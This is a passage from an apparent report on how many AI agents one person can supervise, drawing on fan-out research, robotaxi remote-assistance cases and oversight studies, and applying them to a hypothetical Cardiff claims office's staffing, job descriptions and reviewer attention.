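|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 10 |
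| 27 | 9 | 4 |
| 27 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 54 | 9 | 7 |

The fan-out of 10 in the top row can mislead, because the formula gives the same result for a handler who skims each claim in 3 minutes as for one who reviews it carefully in that time. Neglect time has a similar weakness. Olsen and Goodrich assume that a robot's performance declines the longer its user neglects it, and that neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Someone has to choose that minimum, so a manager who tolerates more mistakes gets a larger fan-out from the same agents.

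A larger fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If Cardiff's agents ran at half speed, each would work alone for 54 minutes and a handler could supervise seven instead of four. But the seven slow agents would finish the same number of claims as the four fast ones, because the handler would still complete one intervention every 9 minutes.

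Both times are harder to measure than they look. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide an intervention into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part when a person has several robots, so a log that records only a handler's typing and clicks will miss most of the intervention. They also expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, so an office that times interventions with two agents per person will underestimate how long they take with eight.

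Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it without a user, by putting a robot at a random place in a simulated world, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Users noticed when a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it early, and they often gave robots shorter tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A software vendor's figure for how long its agent can work unaided may well be too high for the same reasons.

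They also describe two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. The other is to give a person more robots than she can use and count how many are working at regular intervals. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at about eight. That paper's own experiments included tasks with no such plateau, so eight is not a general human limit.

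### Allowing for delays and misplaced trust

The original formula assumes that a person attends to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting, *W*:

fan-out = *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1

Some of the waiting happens because the person is busy with another vehicle, and the rest because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise the vehicle needs her. If each Cardiff agent waits 2 minutes for the handler to finish something else and 4 minutes for her to notice that it needs her, the fan-out falls from 4 to 27/15 + 1, or 2.8.

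To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the person had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays reduced the predicted number of aircraft a person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

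The cut was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants using it became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which display is best. It is better evidence that people can fall behind without knowing it. A manager who looks only at the queue of requests would miss most of that delay.

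An AI agent that asks for help shortens the delay, but only for problems it recognises. If an agent misreads a policy and carries on, someone still has to notice the mistake, and the handler is less likely to notice it while three other agents are asking her questions.

Fan-out is also an upper limit, because a person supervising that many agents is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Two Cardiff agents would keep a handler busy 50% of the time and three would keep her busy 75% of the time, so two is a sensible number to start with and four is too many. This is consistent with queueing theory, in which waits grow steeply as a team approaches full utilisation.

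Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. Suppose a Cardiff agent can work alone for 27 minutes but the handler trusts it for only 15. She will interrupt it early, and her fan-out will be about 2.7 (15/9 + 1). If she trusts it for 45 minutes, it may spend 18 of them stuck or making mistakes.

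*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game that can measure the two times separately. The player sends robots around a simulated escape room to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. Each time she gives a robot a task, she estimates how long it will work alone. She then cannot watch it continuously and has to rely on a countdown based on her estimate, while the software records how long the robot actually keeps working.

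In the *Fan-Out Revisited* study, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could manage, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed this in a less predictable setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes from three experiments that the achievable number depends on how well people's attention matches what the robots can do, not just on the robots' autonomy. If so, a better AI agent will not by itself let a person supervise more agents, because the person also has to learn how long the new agent can be left unattended.

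Perkins also tested commands to groups of robots. Group commands are necessary for very large numbers of robots, but they make it harder to see what an individual robot is doing or to redirect it. Someone who instructs one coordinating agent, which then directs a dozen others, probably makes a similar trade-off. She nominally supervises many agents but knows little about most of them.

### What robotaxis show

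Robotaxis are the best-documented case of one person supporting many AI systems in live service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

Waymo's example does not justify giving an office worker 43 agents, because Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the robotaxis. The vehicle drives itself and sends a question when it meets something ambiguous. A free assistant with the right certification gives advice, which the vehicle can use or reject, and then returns to the pool.

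The questions are also short. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that the average request takes "a matter of seconds" from start to finish, and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. For one person to supervise 43 agents (a fan-out of 43), each agent has to work alone for 42 times as long as an intervention takes. If an answer takes 20 seconds, a vehicle has to work alone for only 14 minutes between questions. A Cardiff handler whose interventions take 9 minutes could supervise 43 agents only if each one worked alone for more than six hours.

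Perkins and colleagues distinguish a person who works as a "help desk" for agents that get stuck from one who owns the problem and decides how to solve it. Waymo's assistants work as a help desk. A claims handler who must find mistakes that an agent missed has a different job, which takes time even when no agent asks for help. A robotaxi can also usually pull over if nobody answers, but a family that needs emergency accommodation has no similarly safe way to wait.

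The ratio of 1 to 43 is rough even for Waymo. Some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any moment, and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential, but it told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected trips so that it has enough staff. An office would do better to copy this method than the ratio.

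Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi companies around the world rely on remote staff to varying degrees. Markey asked seven companies in the United States about their remote staff, and the table draws on their replies.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What it disclosed about their workload |
|---|---|---|
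| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | A fatigue programme, without staffing figures |
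| Tesla | Advise, change the route and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift, for at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | About 70 people on duty, with requests tracked to plan staffing |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Real-time tracking of how busy staff are |

A Tesla operator who is driving a car cannot do anything else, so she can supervise only that car at that moment. An Aurora specialist who advises a truck may be free again quickly. A single ratio for the whole industry would not reflect this difference.

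*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. That is the most useful figure, and without it nobody outside the companies can calculate a fan-out for any of them. The report also gives no staff-to-vehicle ratios. It compares the companies on where staff work, whether they hold US driving licences, and how long a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. Average signal delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, which is short compared with the time a vehicle may wait for an assistant to become free. That wait depends on staffing.

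China's transport ministry instead set a ratio. Its trial guidelines of December 2023 called for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, 3,000 vehicles in service would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check and guarantees some spare staff for days when more vehicles need help. But it doesn't depend on how often vehicles need help or how hard their requests are to handle, so a company that halves the number of requests still needs just as many people.

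#### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can be wrong. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to preliminary findings by the US transport accident investigator, NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

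The vehicle was acting correctly until a person intervened. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, and his office argues that the incident casts doubt on this. The assurance seems least convincing when a vehicle requests human input on a fact it is uncertain about, because it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

The findings do not show whether the assistant was rushed, tired or simply mistaken, so the case is not evidence that 43 vehicles per person is too many. It may also be atypical, since School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites at least 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin but describes an assistant's wrong answer in only one. The case does show why an organisation needs to check whether interventions are correct as well as how long they take, and Waymo measures its assistants on both.

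#### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a human assistant a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

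*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended service in the area and had its vehicles pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

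Fan-out assumes that agents need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. In Cardiff, a handler's four agents could likewise all stop because a flood map is unavailable. If each needs 9 minutes of her help, the last one waits 27 minutes, even though her average workload for the week might look reasonable.

Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first, which is hard if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Urwick's condition about interlocking work applies here. An assistant can support many vehicles that have nothing to do with one another, but on a jammed street the vehicles' problems are connected.

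Waymo's explanation suggests remedies besides adding staff. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since started giving the vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. An escalation rule that staff can manage with 100 agents can overwhelm them with 3,000 agents, because a single event can trigger it in every agent. Organisations should therefore review their escalation rules whenever they add many agents. Having the vehicles send fewer requests is a good solution only if they are usually right without confirmation, which Waymo's account does not show.

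### Claims about office and coding agents

In its 2025 Work Trend Index, Microsoft encouraged companies to consider their "human-agent ratio", meaning how many agents a job needs and how many people must guide them. Both questions are reasonable, but the ratio leaves out how much each agent does and how long its work takes to check. In 2026, Microsoft put more emphasis on checking. It warned that the stakes of human evaluation rise as agents do more, because bad outputs can get through at scale. It advised companies to decide who reviews an agent's performance and who has the authority to change its workflow.

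Some consultancies have suggested much higher numbers. McKinsey wrote in 2025 that a team of two to five people could already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents running a whole business process, or 10 to 50 agents per person. If each agent worked alone for 27 minutes at a time, a person supervising 50 of them would have 33 seconds for each intervention.

The claim could still be true in a sense if each of the 50 agents does one small step and people check only the finished product. The team is then supervising one process, and the number of agents mostly reflects how a software designer divided it up. Another designer could build the same process with five agents. Either way, the number of agents is of little use for staffing without the number of outputs, the time people spend on each and the share of errors they catch.

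One person may not be able to supervise more agents just because each works alone for longer. Suppose a coding agent works alone for six hours and then delivers a change that takes a programmer two hours to read properly. The fan-out is 360/120 + 1, or 4, the same as for a claims agent that works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 9 minutes of attention. If the programmer spends only 20 minutes on each change, the fan-out rises to 19, although the agent is no better than before. Olsen and Goodrich also noticed that a robot that understood instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user would be worse off.

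The experiments described here involved robots and aircraft, and none measured a safe limit for office or coding agents. Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising even from their own simulation to other settings. Perkins and colleagues also note that research and practice can differ widely, citing a 2005 finding that robots in operational use typically needed at least one person each. An organisation should treat any number it hears for claims agents or coding agents as a guess until it has tested that number on its own work.

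### A procedure for setting the span

An office can start with one or two agents per person and spend a few weeks measuring how long an agent works before it needs someone, how long it then waits, and how long the intervention takes, including the time the person spends remembering what the agent was doing. It also has to time a full review of the finished work, since even an agent that never asks for help produces work to check. Logs will miss part of this, so somebody should also observe a few sessions, especially to find delays in noticing that an agent has gone wrong.

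The manager should also ask each handler how long she thinks she can leave an agent unattended, and compare her answers with how long it actually works acceptably. If she is too cautious, showing her the results may let her supervise more agents without changing the software. The comparison also shows when she trusts an agent too much, so the office can find the problem before a customer does.

The span should suit the busiest period, not the average one. Suppose that after a storm, Cardiff's agents need help after 20 minutes instead of 27, and each intervention takes 10 minutes instead of 9. The fan-out falls from 4 to 3, and each agent takes up a third of a handler's time. Two agents would keep her busy for 67% of her time, just under the level at which operators did worse in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Three would leave her no spare time. Cardiff should therefore start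 with two agents per handler, even though the figures for an ordinary week give four.

If she also works phone shifts, either her agents have to stop while she is on the phone or a colleague has to take them over. If both agents stop at the same moment, one will wait 10 minutes, so the office needs a second person or a safe default for any action that can't wait that long.

Before giving each handler more agents, the office should find out how many errors its handlers catch now. It can mix drafts with known errors into the normal work, removing any that handlers miss before they affect a claimant. Some should contain errors that the agent would not have flagged, because a busy handler is most likely to overlook those. Suppose handlers with two agents each catch 75 of 100 test errors. The manager then gives each handler a third agent and repeats the test, including on some busy days.

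Small changes in the result mean little. If the true detection rate stays at 75%, the number of errors caught will usually vary by chance between about 66 and 84 out of 100. With 20 test errors, the usual range is 11 to 19, which is too wide to reveal anything but a large drop. A team of ten handlers can reach 100 test errors in a month if each receives ten. If the result falls clearly below the earlier range, the handlers should go back to two agents each, even if they seem to be coping well. If it doesn't, the manager can keep the third agent and might later test a fourth.

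The office also needs to decide in advance what will bring the number down again. For Cardiff, these triggers might be reasonable:

- Handlers are busy with agents for more than 70% of their time on two days in a row.
- An agent waits longer than the limit for its type of action.
- Handlers catch clearly fewer test errors than before.
- A handler reports that she has lost track of what her agents are doing.
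- The office installs a new version of the agent or gives it a new kind of claim.

The last trigger applies even if the new version is better, because the old measurements do not cover it and the handlers have not yet learned how far to trust it. The 70% figure comes from studies of people controlling vehicles, so Cardiff should replace it with a figure of its own after seeing how detection changes with workload.

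Whoever runs the shift should be able to pause agents without asking permission, since a trigger for pausing them is of little use if the decision has to wait for a weekly meeting. Similarly, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, calls in more of them, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Pausing agents in an office is usually easier than taking cars off the road.

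If many agents send similar requests within a few minutes, such as asking about the same missing flood map, the shift manager should pause those agents, have one person find the answer, and send it to all of them at once.

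## Writing oversight into job descriptions, authority and workload

The Cardiff claims office needs 156 hours a week to review AI drafts and fix the errors that get through, and it has to assign those hours to particular jobs. The office could give every claims handler a share, set up a separate review team, or have handlers review ordinary claims and specialists review the hard ones. It then has to write into the job descriptions what reviewers may decide and which other duties they can drop.

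### Who should do the reviewing

If 24 handlers share the review work, each does 6.5 hours a week, so the manager has to remove 6.5 hours of other duties from each job. Managers can easily get this wrong because the AI system also frees up time. Processing the claims by hand used to take 600 hours a week, or 25 hours per handler. The manager should fill only 18.5 of those 25 hours with other work, such as phone shifts and complaint files. If the manager fills all 25, the handlers have a full week before they review anything.

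In *What is the future of work?*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Ono describes an "AI steward" who compares AI outputs with what people in the field know and then accepts, changes, rejects or stops them. Ono thinks stewardship could be a separate job or part of an existing one, but offers no evidence on which works better. A separate team wouldn't have to consist of claims experts, because, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes, an organisation can train people who aren't experts in the task to detect AI failures. A reviewer trained this way might notice that drafts keep citing an old version of the policy, but she probably couldn't tell whether a roofer's estimate is plausible.

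The table shows a normal week under each arrangement. The mixed arrangement splits Cardiff's claims as before, into 200 complicated ones at 12 minutes each and 1,000 simple ones at 4.8 minutes each.

| | 24 handlers share everything | Team of 8 reviewers | Mixed: 24 handlers, simple claims | Mixed: 3 specialists, complicated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of review and rework per person | 6.5 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 15.2 |
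| Drafts each person reads | 50 | 150 | 42 | 67 |
| Wrong drafts among them | 4 | 12 | 1.5 | 20 |

A member of the separate team sees three times as many wrong drafts as a handler who reviews part-time, so she should learn the system's usual errors faster. Training also takes less time overall. If it takes 15 hours per person, a team of eight needs 120 hours and 24 handlers need 360, and the office may have to repeat some of that training whenever the system changes.

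The team can also be more independent. A full-time reviewer has no claims of her own to process, so she has less reason to approve, unless her team reports to a manager whose bonus depends on how fast claims close.

On the other hand, a full-time reviewer reads about 138 correct drafts a week to find 12 wrong ones, and boredom and loss of skill both make her worse at it. Her career prospects may also suffer if the insurer promotes people for handling claims and she no longer handles any. Handlers who share the reviewing keep their customers, stay in practice and remain in line for promotion.

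Gaube and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which an operator monitors single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, and developers look at the system's behaviour over time. In Cardiff, this would put the most experienced people on the claims where the AI does worst. The office needs three specialists because two would be at 91% utilisation and couldn't cover each other's holidays. The arrangement also makes the handlers' work duller than before, because the specialists get the interesting cases and the handlers get 42 simple drafts a week, with one or two errors among them.

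I expect the mixture to suit Cardiff best if it can reliably tell complicated claims from simple ones. If it can't, sharing the work seems safer than a separate team, as long as the manager actually takes the other duties away.

### What makes review a good job

*The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) offers a way to compare oversight jobs. It groups the features of a job into five categories, whose initials spell SMART.

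| Category | What it includes | How a review job could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, problems to solve | The reviewer reads 150 similar drafts a week |
| Mastery | Feedback, and clarity about one's role | She never hears which approvals led to complaints |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | The software serves one draft at a time, against a countdown |
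| Relational | Support from others, and contact with the people the work helps | She sees claim numbers and speaks to nobody |
| Tolerable | No overload, conflicting demands or clashes with home life | She has review hours on top of a full phone rota |

Parker and Knight found this structure in a survey of 1,107 workers and in a second sample of 709. They also surveyed 573 people three times, and each category predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through factors such as how meaningful people found their work. Among 108 employees, some scores also correlated with leaders' ratings of their performance. These studies cover work in general, and a satisfied reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more errors. But the categories overlap with the conditions for effective oversight, since feedback helps a reviewer recognise errors and varied work helps her pay attention.

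### Experts who went back to their old job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to check an AI model's marks. The participants were in four groups of three, two of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. The model had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

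Most participants began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later decided that this was inefficient and the goal unachievable. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one participant said. Another knew the task was to oversee the AI but went back to old marking habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Participants said they felt frustrated, bored or useless, and some felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish the work in their free time.

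When participants discussed better approaches, they disagreed about what to look for. Some wanted to find points that the AI had wrongly awarded, others to protect students just below the pass mark, and others would have picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. These choices affect who benefits from oversight. A participant who checked only answers with full marks could only lower a student's mark, and felt bad about it. Another, who looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience. Similarly, a claims handler who looks only for overpayments will save the insurer money but never help a customer whom the system has underpaid.

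The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two replaced the accept and reject buttons for individual answers with a single button to finish the task, because the individual buttons encouraged people to mark everything again. One separated finding errors from fixing them. All four added ways to sort or group the answers to help them concentrate on the important ones. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model into twelve points for designers to consider, such as whether the interface makes the overseer's role clear.

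The study had only twelve participants, who tried the task once and had no experience of AI marking, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also examined how participants worked and felt, not how many wrong marks they found. But all of them knew the subject and had graded before, so lack of expertise doesn't explain why they struggled. They had more to read than they could get through and no rule for choosing what to skip.

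### Tutors who doubted that their corrections mattered

The eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant had a more manageable load, since they could leave most of its 2,493 interactions unread. In questionnaires, they rated the work as tolerable and their freedom in doing it as high, but many still disliked it. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job is to help students. Staff need protected hours for oversight, but those hours don't make the work feel worthwhile.

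Faas and colleagues held a workshop with the tutors after six weeks, made six changes to the interface in week 9, and held another workshop after week 12.

| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Tutors liked the control, but the work remained repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | It created "a sense of community" |
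| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who could not reply | It made some interventions feel more direct, but did little to connect tutors with students |
| Revised assistant | Used the tutors' feedback to shorten the assistant's explanations and make its hints less revealing | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but wanted continuing changes |

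After the changes, the sense of mastery rose for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same. Although the tutors had praised peer sharing, only one rated the work as more relational than before, and the rest rated it the same or lower. Faas and colleagues suspect that once tutors had seen how sociable the work could be, they noticed how little contact it still offered.

Seven of the eight tutors raised doubts about their impact in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second, after the assistant had changed in response to their feedback. One asked whether anyone would value their reviews and use them to improve the AI.

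Tutors also didn't know what a good answer from the assistant looked like. One noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The tutors asked for shared guidance, partly out of fairness to students. Better software can show reviewers where they disagree, but as Faas and colleagues point out, someone responsible for the system has to decide what it should do.

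The study included few tutors and no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. All six changes arrived together near the end of term, when the tutors were busier with other work. The results are therefore weak evidence about any single feature. The finding that the doubt persisted is more convincing, because tutors clearly could not tell from a single update what any particular correction had achieved.

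Cardiff could address that cause with fairly little staff time. Its reviewers catch about 72 wrong drafts a week. Somebody could group these by type, decide what to change, and tell the reviewers each month what the office did about them, including which corrections it rejected and why. A half-hour monthly meeting for all 24 handlers would average less than 3 hours a week of their combined time.

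### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. The accident began while workers were clearing a clog. It had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline attributed it primarily to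 human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that public attention settled on them and passed over the people who had designed the control room and managed the plant.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could learn of a malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. So a person seems most exposed to unfair blame when she could see part of the problem and appeared to have the power to stop it. A claims handler with an "approve" button fits this description fairly well. Elish studied how Americans perceived a few famous accidents, not legal liability, so her cases don't show how often people are unfairly blamed in this way.

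*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the concept to a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have 96 seconds for each. When the agent wrongly freezes customers' accounts, her approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed, and the organisation remains accountable for the harm.

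People may not feel responsible for decisions they could not really make. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen listed six possible actions, but an AI system let each participant choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

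All participants in the experiment could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them did not save the drone. A claims office can create a similar false choice by giving handlers a "reject" button that sends the claim to a queue nobody has time to work on. The experiment is only suggestive about real jobs, because it measured feelings after a simulation and the scenario had no employer for participants to blame.

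Giving a handler both authority and time reduces the problem, because she needs time to find out that a decision is bad and authority to prevent it. Authority alone could make her position worse, because after a serious error the insurer can say that she was free to stop the system. She should therefore be able to mark a draft "not reviewed" when her time runs out, and the draft should then wait. The office then has an accurate record of the shortage, and the manager who set the workload has to answer for it.

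### What the job description has to settle

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees a system, including each person's skills, authority and responsibilities. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two official overseers. A job description can reduce this risk by specifying the following points.

- What the reviewer checks, and against what standard. "Check the output" leaves her to guess, as the markers and tutors had to. The standard should say which documents to read, which errors matter most, and that an underpayment counts as much as an overpayment.
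- How many hours she has. "20% of the job" could mean 7.5 of her 37.5 contracted hours, or 5 of the 25 that remain after leave, breaks and meetings. Across 24 handlers, the difference is 60 hours a week.
- What she can overrule or stop. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can override one result, while the clinical lead can suspend the AI for a whole group of conditions. Cardiff could let any handler pause the system for one type of claim. Even if she paused every claim for an hour by mistake, she would delay only about 32.
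- Who takes the cases she can't judge, and how soon that person has to answer.
- Who covers when she is away. Leave and sickness mean that only about 20 of the 24 handlers are at work on an average day, so each of them has to do 7.7 hours a week, not 6.5.
- How the office judges her work. If rejecting a draft means deciding the claim by hand, it takes 30 minutes, in which she could have approved five others. A target for claims closed therefore punishes her for finding errors. A quota for rejections would be no better, since she could meet it by rejecting correct drafts.

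Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of European guidance, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), adds that operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

For a Cardiff handler who shares the work, the text might read:

> You review the AI system's draft decisions on the types of claim you are qualified to handle. You check each draft against the policy wording, the photographs and the customer's letters, using the office's written review standard. You have eight hours for review and rework in every week you are at work, and you take no calls during that time. In a busy week, your manager may add up to two hours, which replace routine filing. Only the head of claims may cancel review hours, and drafts wait when that happens.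 You may change or reject any draft without permission. If the system seems to be repeating a serious error, you may pause it for that type of claim and must tell the shift manager immediately. If you cannot finish a check, you mark the draft "not reviewed". You pass claims you cannot judge to the senior handler on duty, who replies within one working day. When you are away, the shift manager assigns your review hours to a trained colleague. We assess your reviews by auditing a sample of your approvals and rejections. You have no target for speed or for the share of drafts you approve. The head of claims is responsible for providing enough review hours, and tells you each month what has changed because of reviewers' corrections.

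With about 20 handlers at work, eight hours each barely covers the normal 156 hours. Each handler's two flexible hours lower utilisation to about 77%. The office loses less by reserving these hours than it would through idle time, because handlers can spend them on filing in a quiet week.

A full-time reviewer's job description would need to say more about variety and prospects. After review and rework, each member of the team of eight has about 5.5 hours a week left, enough to decide 11 ordinary claims by hand if those claims can wait when the review queue grows. The description should also name the jobs that reviewing can lead to. One possibility is what Ono calls an "AI work architect", who decides which tasks to give to AI, sets its limits and chooses where a person must approve. Someone who has read thousands of the system's drafts would know a good deal about where approval is needed.

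## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

A claims handler with eight protected hours a week for review can still approve a wrong draft. Her attention may slip late in a long session, she may stop expecting errors after dozens of correct drafts, or she may trust the AI system over her own reading of the file. Over the years, she may also lose the skill to tell a good decision from a bad one. Psychologists have studied these problems for decades, often in professional inspectors. In some inspection jobs, the law limits how much one person may inspect.

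### Why careful people miss errors

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited came from experiments in which people watched for a simple, rare signal. Attention seems to last longer when people inspect complicated images. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month study at an international airport, where 22 security screeners examined X-ray images of cabin bags for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to the usual 20. Software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some of the images and recorded whether the screeners caught them.

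At a low or average pace, the detection rate stayed stable for the whole hour. It fell over time only when images came quickly, because screeners sped up. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from another airport in 2016. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled.

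The four-month study probably makes long sessions look a little safer than they are. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the data on later minutes came mostly from people who still felt fine. Both studies suggest that pace matters at least as much as duration. A handler who spends 6 minutes on each draft works far more slowly than an airport screener, so the figures don't apply directly to that work. If they apply at all, limits on session length matter most in busy weeks, when managers are most tempted to waive them.

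Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything conclude sooner that nothing is there.

This means a better AI system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose the Cardiff system's error rate falls from 8% to 0.8%, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 75% to 60% as a result. About 4 wrong decisions a week would get through instead of 24, so customers would still be much better off. But the insurer would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch three errors in four.

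People also defer to a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, even though half of the cases had no planted errors and all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice.

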